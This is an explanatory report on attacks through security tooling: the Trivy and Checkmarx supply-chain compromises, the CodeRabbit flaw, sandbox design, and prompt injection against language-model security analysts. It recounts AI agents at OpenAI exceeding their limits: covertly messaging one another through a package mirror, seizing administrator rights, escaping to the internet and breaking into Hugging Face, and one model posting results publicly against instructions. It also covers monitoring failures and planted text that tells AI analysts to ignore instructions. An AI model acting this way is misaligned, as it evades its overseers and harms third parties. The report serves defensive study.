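Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and began to replace its credentials. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the official advisory on the next attack, attributes it to Aqua replacing the credentials over a few days without disabling all the old ones at once. An intruder with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials as Aqua put them in place.

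Revoking all the old credentials before issuing new ones would have closed that gap, but it would also have stopped every automated release until each workflow had its replacement, which is a lot of work when 33 workflows share a token. BoostSecurity at first suspected that Aqua had never replaced the token, but published this as an early finding that it had not fully checked.

Mandiant, which was helping victims, was less sure where the theft had happened. Its technology chief, Charles Carmakal, thought the first credentials came from outside the victim's systems, perhaps from a partner or an engineer's personal computer, according to CyberScoop's *Experts warn of a ‘loud and aggressive’ extortion wave following Trivy hack*. Aqua kept to its explanation in its 1 April update. The flawed workflow and the February logs support Aqua's explanation, though the advisory describes the overlap between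 old and new credentials only as a possible way the attacker kept access.

### 19 March

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved nearly all the version labels of the Trivy action to malicious code. Burckhardt counted 75 of 76 labels, but the official advisory gives 76 of 77. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) contains both numbers. For each label, the attackers copied the author, date and description of the original version so that the project's history looked normal at a glance.

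They also moved all seven labels of a companion action, setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. Finally, they used aqua-bot to start Trivy's own release process, which built a malicious version, 0.69.4, and distributed it through the usual channels. The release process fetched the malicious code during the build. The code was never in the main branch of Trivy's source, so reviewing that branch would not have revealed it.

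The altered action collected passwords, keys and tokens from the machine and sent them to the attackers before running the real scan. Microsoft (2026) notes that scans could therefore appear successful while the action stole the secrets. This subversion was unusual because the attackers had changed the tool's code but had no reason to change its results, since a normal scan result helped hide the theft.

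Aqua reports that the maintainers identified and contained the attack at 20:38 UTC, but the Trivy action's labels still led to malicious code for another nine hours. The advisory gives these periods of exposure:

| Altered component | Period (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy action | 19 March, 17:43 to 20 March, 05:40 | About 12 hours |
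| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 to 23 March, 01:40 | About 10 hours |

The attackers also interfered with the response. They deleted the online discussion where users had been following the February break-in. When a new discussion opened, 47 accounts buried the technical messages under generic praise within 12 seconds.

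The last row of the table covers a second round of the attack. On 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials to put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software. They also made some of Aqua's internal projects public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that customers who had downloaded the affected versions between the evening of 19 March and early 23 March might have had credentials stolen.

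The standard package from Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software, was not affected, according to the official advisory and a later guide from BoostSecurity. The firm's first report had listed Homebrew among the distributors of the malicious version.

The malware contained the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group that steals data and extorts its owners. Aqua and Burckhardt acknowledge that someone else could have planted the name, but they found similarities between the malware and the group's earlier tools. The advisory treats the March attack as a continuation of February's, but different people could have been behind the two attacks, since criminals also sell and share stolen credentials.

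In August, Australian police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. The police allege that both were principal participants in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

### Users and victims

Burckhardt counted more than 10,000 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the Trivy action. Not all of them ran the malicious code, because some were pinned or did not run that night. Carmakal said in late March that Mandiant knew of over 1,000 affected environments in online business software, and that the number might grow by as many as 10,000.

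Later totals cover all of TeamPCP's attacks, not just the Trivy compromise. Otto (2026) reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, and Underhill (2026) reports more than 500,000 stolen credentials in *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*.

The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, partly because the Commission had received a compromised version through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. That day they ran TruffleHog, a security tool that searches for exposed credentials, to find more keys and passwords. They also used the stolen key to create a new one under an existing user's name,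 which was less likely to attract attention.

The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later, about unusual network traffic and activity in the account. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. Another criminal group, ShinyHunters, published the data on 28 March. The attackers did not need to exploit any weakness in the software that the Commission scanned with Trivy.

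### From one tool to the next

On 23 March the attackers reached a second maker of security tools, Checkmarx. Its free scanner KICS checks the files that describe how a company's cloud systems should be set up, so it too runs in pipelines. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that 35 of the KICS action's labels led to malicious code for almost four hours. The project was taken down shortly after a user filed a public report. Hartman (2026) found in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that all 91 labels of a second Checkmarx action were compromised, which was worse than the company's notice suggested.

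Checkmarx (2026) says attackers probably got in with credentials stolen through Trivy. The company's recovery then went much as Aqua's had. On 22 April, according to Checkmarx's timeline, attackers used cached credentials to publish another malicious version of KICS and altered extensions for code editors. Three days later, criminals leaked data they had copied from the company's GitHub projects on 30 March. In May, an outside service account published an altered Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, another pipeline system.

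The campaign soon moved beyond security tools. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) lists LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, along with a library from the communications company Telnyx and JavaScript packages from five publishers. According to Hartman, the recruitment company Mercor was the first victim to come forward.

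Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, cites a description of TeamPCP's method as a cycle. The group puts malware in a tool that programmers use, the malware steals credentials from programmers who make other tools, and the group then infects those tools. Security scanners suit this method because they run in many pipelines, including those that publish other scanners.

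### CodeRabbit

In August 2025, Kudelski Security described a flaw in CodeRabbit, a service that reviews proposed code changes with language models. The code under review could take over the service, even though nobody had tampered with CodeRabbit's own code.

Besides its language models, CodeRabbit ran conventional analysers, including Rubocop, a checker for Ruby code. Rubocop takes its settings from a file in the project it checks, and those settings can make it load extra code. This is useful when a team checks its own work, but CodeRabbit ran Rubocop on its own servers against any customer's project, so a customer could supply code for those servers to run.

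Kudelski's researchers tried this with a project of their own. They found that the analyser could access credentials, including the private key that CodeRabbit used to prove its identity to GitHub. An attacker with that key could have read and changed code in about a million projects whose owners had installed the service.

The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025. CodeRabbit disabled Rubocop, replaced the credentials, and then moved Rubocop into the sandbox where it said the tool should already have been running. It found no sign that anyone had misused the flaw. The language models played no part in the failure. As in Trivy's flawed workflow, a stranger's code ran in an environment that held powerful credentials. The damage could have been much greater because so many customers had given one service permission to change their code.

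### Pinning and the need for updates

Pinning protected most users who had done it, but a fingerprint covers only the code it was computed from, not anything that code later downloads. According to the official advisory, users of the Trivy action were safe if they had pinned it to an uncompromised version from after 9 April 2025. Earlier versions called setup-trivy by its label, so users who had pinned one of those could still receive malicious code through it. Users who had pinned the action but set it to fetch the latest Trivy were also exposed.

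A fingerprint also doesn't show that the code is good. The attackers poisoned Trivy's release process by making it use a forged version of a common GitHub component, which they pinned by its fingerprint. BoostSecurity points out that the edit looked like good security practice. The forged version carried a well-known developer's name but had no digital signature, and BoostSecurity argues that a rule requiring signatures would have blocked it. That would be true only if the attackers couldn't switch the rule off, and BoostSecurity suspected that the stolen token had some administrator rights.

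GitHub also offers immutable releases, a setting that prevents changes to a version after publication. Trivy's maintainers had turned it on in early March. According to the advisory, this protected 0.35.0, the only label of the Trivy action that the attackers did not move. Burckhardt suggests instead that the attackers' software skipped 0.35.0 because that label already pointed to the code they were using as a base. Older labels lacked this protection, and after moving them the attackers apparently locked them in their malicious state. That would explain why GitHub displayed them as immutable and why the maintainers could not restore them under their old names.

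The main objection to pinning is that a pinned tool does not receive urgent fixes. Microsoft fixed several of the Defender flaws through automatic updates, and anyone who had pinned the engine would have stayed exposed. CERT-EU recommends both pinning pipeline tools and keeping them up to date. Teams can do both by regularly checking newer versions and moving the pin to them, but this takes work, and neglecting it leaves the pipeline running an old scanner with known flaws.

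A short delay is a reasonable compromise. The malicious versions in the table and the altered KICS labels were all available for less than a day, so waiting 24 hours before installing a routine update would have avoided them. It would not have avoided the editor extension of February, which was up for 34 hours. Aqua's paying customers benefited from such a delay because the company's commercial product uses a copy of Trivy that trails the free one and passes through a security review first. Aqua found no indication that the malicious version ever entered the commercial product. Waiting works only if someone finds the problem in the meantime, but this need not be a user who installed the update early. Burckhardt's firm, Socket, scans newly published code automatically and flagged the altered labels that same evening.

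How long to wait before installing an update depends on the tool. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws in Cisco's mail gateway when patches came out, and anyone can send a gateway a hostile file, so waiting even a day to patch it is dangerous. A scanner in a company's pipeline mostly reads the company's own code. Trivy also downloads its list of known flaws separately from the program, so a pinned copy still receives new entries. For a tool of this kind, a bad update on 19 March was a greater risk than being a day behind.

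### Keeping credentials away from the scanner

Short-lived credentials are less useful to thieves. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* found no evidence that the malware had used any short-lived credentials, and suggests that they may have expired before the attackers could try. But credentials won't always expire in time. In February, aqua-bot's token was in use 19 minutes after hackerbot-claw's code ran, and a program that steals credentials could also use them immediately. In the European Commission's case, the attackers used the stolen key to make a new one, so even a key that expired within the hour could have given them lasting access. A short lifetime helps much more if the credential also has narrow permissions.

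A better defense is to give the scanner no valuable credentials. A scanner only needs to read code and write a report, so it can run in a separate job that has no keys for publishing software or managing cloud accounts. BoostSecurity's guide recommends this split. A malicious Trivy could then have stolen the source code but not the Commission's cloud key, even if the user had not pinned the right version or waited long enough. Keeping CodeRabbit's private key where Rubocop could not access it would have protected CodeRabbit's customers in the same way.

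The separation takes more effort to set up, and some scans need access, for instance to a private software library or to a cloud account whose settings they check. A read-only credential is often enough for these scans. The problem is harder to fix on developers' own computers, where many people run Trivy under their normal account, alongside the credentials for everything they are logged in to. On Linux machines, the malicious version also installed a persistent program that could fetch further instructions.

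## Sandboxes and the services they depend on

Sandboxing was the remedy in several of the earlier cases, including Defender's and CodeRabbit's, but it works only if nothing can escape the sandbox. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a sandbox at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through a service that OpenAI had installed so that they wouldn't need direct internet access.

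### Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes are containers, virtual machines, or containers inside virtual machines. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the operating system restricts to part of the computer. The programs get their own files and network connection and a limited share of memory and processor time, but they use the same kernel as everything else on the machine. A container can therefore start in a fraction of a second, and one computer can run hundreds.

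The shared kernel is also the main weakness of containers. Programs need the kernel for almost everything they do with files, memory and networks, and Linux, which runs most containers, accepts several hundred kinds of request. A flaw in how it handles one of them may let a program take over the whole machine, including every other container on it. For this reason, iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that containers "don't contain". It also warns that user namespaces, a common countermeasure, may make the problem worse. They let a program act as administrator inside its container without special rights outside it, but they also open up parts of the kernel that normally only administrators can use, and those parts have flaws too.

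A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. On the host computer, a program called a hypervisor divides the processor and memory among the virtual machines. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor, which usually exposes much less to attack than a full kernel. The virtual machines share the physical hardware, the hypervisor, and the software that imitates disks and network cards. Each also runs a complete operating system, which takes more memory and makes it slower to start. Light versions, often called microVMs, leave out most of the imitated devices. Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018, can start one in about an eighth of a second.

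Virtual machines fail less often than containers, but in March 2025 Broadcom fixed flaws in its VMware products that attackers had apparently already used to get from a virtual machine to the host.

### Flaws in malware-analysis sandboxes

Malware-analysis sandboxes usually run samples in virtual machines, because Windows malware needs a copy of Windows to infect and the operator can wipe a virtual machine afterwards. In 2015 Jason Geffner of CrowdStrike found a flaw, named VENOM, in the code that several popular virtual-machine programs used to imitate a floppy-disk drive. The flaw could let code inside a virtual machine take over the host. The faulty code dated from 2004 and in some products stayed active even when the owner had disabled the drive.

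Other flaws are in the software around the virtual machine. In 2014 the developers of Cuckoo, a widely used open-source sandbox, fixed a flaw in the component that collects results. The flaw could let a sample write files on the host. Fortinet has repeatedly fixed flaws in the administration pages of its commercial sandbox, FortiSandbox. An attacker might exploit such flaws without submitting a sample.

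Public reports of malware escaping from an analysis sandbox in a real attack are rare. Most malware authors have little reason to try, since a sample that shows no malicious behavior during analysis gets classified as harmless.

### Why sandboxes have openings

A sandbox with no connections would be safer but nearly useless, because analysts need a connection to get out a record of what a sample did. Much malware also waits for instructions from its operator's server and does little without them, so many analysis sandboxes provide a filtered internet connection or imitate one.

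Modern programs consist largely of ready-made packages from public repositories, and an AI agent that writes and runs software may have to install dozens of them before anything works. A package mirror is an internal copy of these repositories, meant to let machines install packages without direct internet access. When a machine requests a package that the mirror does not have, the mirror typically downloads it and keeps it for the next request. Mirrors are good security practice in most companies because they give the security team one place to block malicious packages and delay new versions. A delay of a day or so would have helped many of Trivy's users. But a mirror that downloads on request needs internet access and must accept requests from the machines it serves. If one of those machines can misuse the mirror to contact other addresses, that machine is effectively online.

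Mirrors often require a login. Giving each sandbox its own read-only credential, valid for one task, means building a system that can issue and revoke thousands of them. Sharing one credential is much simpler, but then it's hard to tell from the mirror's records which agent did what, and revoking the credential cuts off every agent at once.

Monitoring requires connections too. Logs are safest on a machine that the hostile code cannot reach, as the Cisco gateway case showed, but the log collector on that machine has to accept data from the sandbox. APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's current setup, lists connections that the company still has to keep open for performance measurements, logs and identity checks.

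### OpenAI's mirror, May and June 2026

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. In its research environment, each training or test run had its own container with programming tools, a browser and a way to install packages. Some tasks were meant to run without internet access, while others could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package mirror made by the software company JFrog, and gave the agents a shared credential for it.

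In the earliest known misuse, on 20 April, agents wrote a file to the mirror, which was there only to supply packages. On 8 May an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried to get them through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the mirror became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The shared credential let them write to the mirror, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. On 26 May agents also used the mirror to reach the internet.

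According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the mirror's failure in July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research, and they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in the period they examined.

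### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products.

The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that it was using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

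OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test sets off hacking alerts, so tracing an alert to the test seems to explain it. The monitoring had worked, and the people who read the alert had much of the information they needed. But they apparently lacked a rule that an agent using a shared service in this way must be stopped, even during a hacking test.

The agents kept control of the mirror for another week. Responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level break-in only after the agents overloaded the mirror late on 4 July and it stopped working. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, withdrew the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt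 mirror.

OpenAI had treated the problem as a break-in to one server and repaired that server. The new mirror still accepted requests from the agents and could still contact the internet, so another unknown flaw in Artifactory was enough to let the agents reach the internet again.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that ran its container. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to connect to the internet directly, and it then got out through the Artifactory mirror. A stronger virtual machine would have protected the host computer but would not have blocked this route, because the agents could already reach the mirror from inside their containers.

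The mirror was also a weak point because other machines rely on what it supplies. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in its store with one of their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. Another weakness was that the mirror kept material from one test to the next. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in its storage and used them to regain administrator rights.

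### Hugging Face's dataset workers

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to their test there. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. These credentials, which had been exposed in the dataset before the incident, allowed the agents to upload data.

Anyone can publish a dataset on Hugging Face, and its servers open datasets automatically, for instance to show visitors the first few rows. Like the mail gateway in the first example, the machines that do this, called workers, were built on the assumption that inspecting a stranger's file is harmless. On 11 July a specially prepared dataset caused a worker to disclose credentials, and later that day an agent ran its own commands on a worker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to two parts of the dataset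 processing that could run code supplied with a dataset.

The damage spread because agents on the workers could reach valuable credentials. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together). According to OpenAI, by 13 July they had run code on 41 workers, taken full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code projects. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean.

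This second failed assumption did not depend on the first. Anyone with an ordinary account could have uploaded such a dataset, even without an AI agent. CodeRabbit had made a similar mistake with Rubocop. If Hugging Face's workers had run in sandboxes with no production credentials and no route to the clusters' controls, an attacker could have used a hostile dataset to take over a worker, but probably not much else.

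The sandbox of a third company, the cloud provider Modal, did hold. Agents took over an application that a Modal customer had put on the internet without requiring a login. Modal said that its platform and the isolation between its customers remained intact. But the customer's container had an internet connection, so the agents could use it as a base for attacking Hugging Face without escaping from it.

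### How the two companies noticed

OpenAI and Hugging Face each found part of the intrusion before they knew that they were investigating the same one.

| July 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Cybersecurity tests continue | Agents break in and spread |
| 13 to 16 | Agents again target OpenAI's own network | Staff detect and contain the intrusion, then disclose it on the 16th |
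| 17 | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's data | |
| 19 | An alert about unusual activity involving the mirror's credentials; staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contact the company | Staff confirm that they had already replaced two of them |
| 21 | The company discloses its role | |

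According to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's mirror. The first news reports made OpenAI's detection sound more direct than it was. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, wrote that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company.

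Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own logs and used language models to help sort the alerts. It later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread over a weekend, so the change suggests the earlier alerts did not reach anyone that quickly.

Before OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them. Even so, a tool that monitors a research network is exposed to any agent that escapes its sandbox there, and this tool's credentials were kept in the same store as the others.

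### Stronger isolation and continual testing

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required microVMs for all tasks in the affected environment, and at first denied those tasks any outbound connection. It cut the tasks off from Artifactory and later removed the mirror from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all use and further training of the model behind most of the activity.

A separate case suggests why the old sandboxes had seemed adequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role in the attack, describes a model that was told to report its results only in an internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step, so the flaw may have been there all along without being found. OpenAI paused internal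 access to the model and restored it in limited form after adding monitoring of whole sessions.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was removing shared services that might be vulnerable, cutting standing privileges and testing its defences with its own models. OpenAI also assumes that parts of the new design will fail, so high-risk tasks have one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. Taking over a single task or supporting service should therefore not be enough to reach the internet.

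OpenAI also expanded automated monitoring of what its models write while reasoning and what they do with tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI improved them using lessons from the incident. Speed also matters once an attack is under way, as on 11 July, when only 29 minutes passed between the upload of the first hostile dataset and the appearance of Hugging Face's credentials on the message board.

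### The September pause

On 20 September another model in training escaped a restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. This time the fault was in DNS filtering (DNS is the system that translates web addresses into network addresses). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

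OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026). OpenAI decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

Detection had improved greatly since the spring, when agents used the mirror for weeks before anyone opened a security incident, but the failed shutdown undid much of the benefit. By November OpenAI had a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and jobs were to stop automatically if monitoring found that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

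### Training on a stored web

In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train without live internet access. They now search and browse a large collection of stored web pages instead. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A stored copy prevents agents from writing to outside sites as well as from attacking them. Preventing writes matters because agents can leave each other messages without a package mirror. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers reported in September roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites.

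OpenAI then told its strongest models to break out of the new environment, and used hundreds of billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on the attempt. Some agents escaped from microVMs. Others, in separate virtual machines on the same computer, passed messages through shared hardware. APPSO also describes a way out through the service that collects performance measurements. Like the mirror, that service was reachable from inside the sandbox and could reach the outside.

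OpenAI fixed the flaws and contributed patches to the Linux kernel and to Docker's Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers, three open-source projects that many other companies use to run containers. Users of those projects benefit from the tests even if they never run an AI agent.

It is less clear how much the tests show about unprompted escapes. In most of the tests of covert messages, the agents received hints about where to look or how to encode a message, and some commentators objected that OpenAI had given the agents all the tools. Others replied that a test of defences should favour the attacker. The second view is more convincing when the aim is to find flaws, since a flaw is worth fixing whether or not the agent had help. But the hints make it hard to use the results to estimate how often agents would escape by themselves.

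Kitson reports that OpenAI says its monitoring now catches every attempt to get past its security. The claim can only cover attempts OpenAI knows about, including those it ordered. The company expects that more capable models may find weaknesses nobody has seen yet.

### What isolation costs

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A significant number of tasks involving Astra, its next model at the time, were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environment. Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

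The loss of usefulness is harder to measure. As 程 points out, models have to practise finding information and operating websites and software, and training that leaves these out no longer resembles the work they will do later. A stored copy of the web preserves much of that practice, but its pages go out of date and some are bound to be missing. It also substitutes poorly for sites that respond to the user, such as shops or booking systems. Developers can build working imitations of these sites, but each takes effort and covers only a small part of the real web.

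Isolation can also make a task impossible without anyone noticing. The agents that misused the mirror on 8 and 12 May needed files that their sandboxes blocked, though OpenAI had not meant the tasks to be impossible. Anyone who isolates a sandbox therefore has to check that each task can still be completed inside it, or at least give the agent an accepted way to report that a task is impossible.

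Software packages are the easier problem, because a company can fill a mirror in advance, make it read-only and cut its connection to the internet, which removes the route that OpenAI's agents used. But someone then has to predict which packages the agents will need, and an agent that needs a different one has to wait or do without. The company must also bring in security fixes by hand or through a separate, tightly controlled transfer. This inconvenience is easy to justify for tests of hacking ability, where the tasks are known beforehand and the agents are likely to probe whatever they can reach. It is harder to justify for an everyday coding assistant, whose users expect it to install whatever a new task requires.

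A sandbox's monitoring connections are the riskiest ones for a company to cut. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation currently unfeasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. Cutting these connections would leave an agent fewer ways out, but it would also make it harder for staff to notice an agent using one that remained.

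## Language models that read hostile evidence

Sandbox logs and reports contain a lot of text that an attacker chose. Defenders increasingly give this text to language-model analysts. These analysts, and the coding agents that review strangers' software, depend on the fourth trust assumption, that evidence is not an instruction.

### Orders and evidence in one prompt

A language model receives its task and its material in a single text called a prompt. To check a script, a defender's program might send the model a question asking whether the script is malicious, followed by the script itself. The script's author may have added a comment for the model, for example that the security team has already approved the file. If the model acts on the comment instead of treating it as evidence, the author has carried out a prompt injection without any access to the defender's computers.

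In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, technical director David C explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than a similar attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built website, a visitor could type an SQL command into a form and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. They predict the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes an order from a piece of evidence. Developers can mark the evidence or train a model to give it less weight, which makes an injection less likely to work but does not rule it out.

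The problem is acute in security work because the attacker writes much of what the model reads. To reach an AI office assistant, an attacker must first place text on a web page or in a document that the assistant will later open. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security logs remove this step. Anyone who contacts a company's public server leaves a log entry and chooses parts of it, such as the requested address or the username in a failed login. The same request can carry both an attack and an instruction for the model to ignore it. The defender can't simply discard the attacker's text, because it is evidence of the attack.

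AI agents that test a defender's systems for weaknesses by attacking them have the same problem. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested one such tool, CAI, which Mayoral-Vilches's company makes. They pointed it at web servers whose pages presented a disguised command as a discovery worth investigating. In their main example, the agent decoded the command and prepared to run it within 20 seconds. The researchers stopped the agent before it ran the command, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine.

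All 14 variants of the attack worked at first, even though CAI already labelled web content as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label may have made the model trust the content more. They then added four layers of defence and reported that none of the attacks still worked. This is good evidence that the defences stop those 14 variants, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about them and writes a different attack.

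### Poisoned logs

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes a model's judgement of an attack. For each test condition, they generated 80 harmless log entries and 120 that recorded attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords or run commands. They planted text in one field of every attack entry. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The model had no tools, so the worst it could do was give bad advice.

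The tests used four kinds of planted text. The first was a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, and the second was a similar order made to look like encoded data. The third was a false claim of authority, such as a fake note from the security team. The fourth imitated the format of the logs, so that the entry seemed to end and a verdict seemed to follow.

They tested each of these with four defence modes. The first had no defence, and the model received the entries as plain text. In the second, they labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. In the other two, they kept the labels and either filtered for suspicious phrases or restricted the answer to a few fixed choices. The table gives the success rates of the two kinds of text that worked best.

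| Task and planted text | No defence | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated format | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated format | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated format | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

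The blunt order never led the model to label an attack as harmless, and the order disguised as encoded data failed on every task. As a rough control, these failures suggest that gpt-4o-mini recognised nearly all the attacks when the planted text was unpersuasive, so the high rates in the table are probably due to the planted text and not to the model missing attacks anyway.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. Unlike a label, which is either right or wrong, a summary can omit an attack or understate it without calling the entry harmless. An automatic check for the word "benign" would not catch this.

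Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no defence to 11.8 percent with fixed choices. This average makes the defence look better than it is, because it includes the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would avoid. With fixed choices, the best attack on each task still succeeded in 33, 38 and 20 percent of cases.

The exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Pandey and Bhujang tested one small model, released by OpenAI in 2024, on artificial logs, and did not include attackers who adjust their text after seeing what fails. They also built a program that simulated a language-model analyst using results from earlier studies. It predicted that blunt orders would work 92 percent of the time on an undefended labelling task, but the real rate was zero, so their own results may go out of date as quickly as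 the earlier ones.

### Malware addressed to AI analysts

Malware authors have been including text aimed at AI analysts since at least early 2025. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected 84 such samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It contained a comment telling AI tools that the script only calculated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four authors.

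Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) was the first public report of malware containing instructions meant to mislead a language model that analyzes it, according to the security firm SentinelOne's research team. In June 2025 Check Point examined Skynet, an apparently unfinished program with text that told the model to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instructions.

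The security firm Koi later found a similar sentence in a malicious package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular code checker and stole passwords and keys from the computers of people who installed it. Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of the sentence, but Koi does not know whether the sentence fooled any other tool. The greater failure was that npm had not removed the package, although an open-source security project had identified an earlier version as malicious almost two years earlier, in February 2024. Downloads were approaching 17,000.

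Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a larger test. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026 it found a script with thousands of comment lines assuring AI auditors that it was safe. Its researchers then added such comments to 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive, and gave these to seven models in 18,400 requests.

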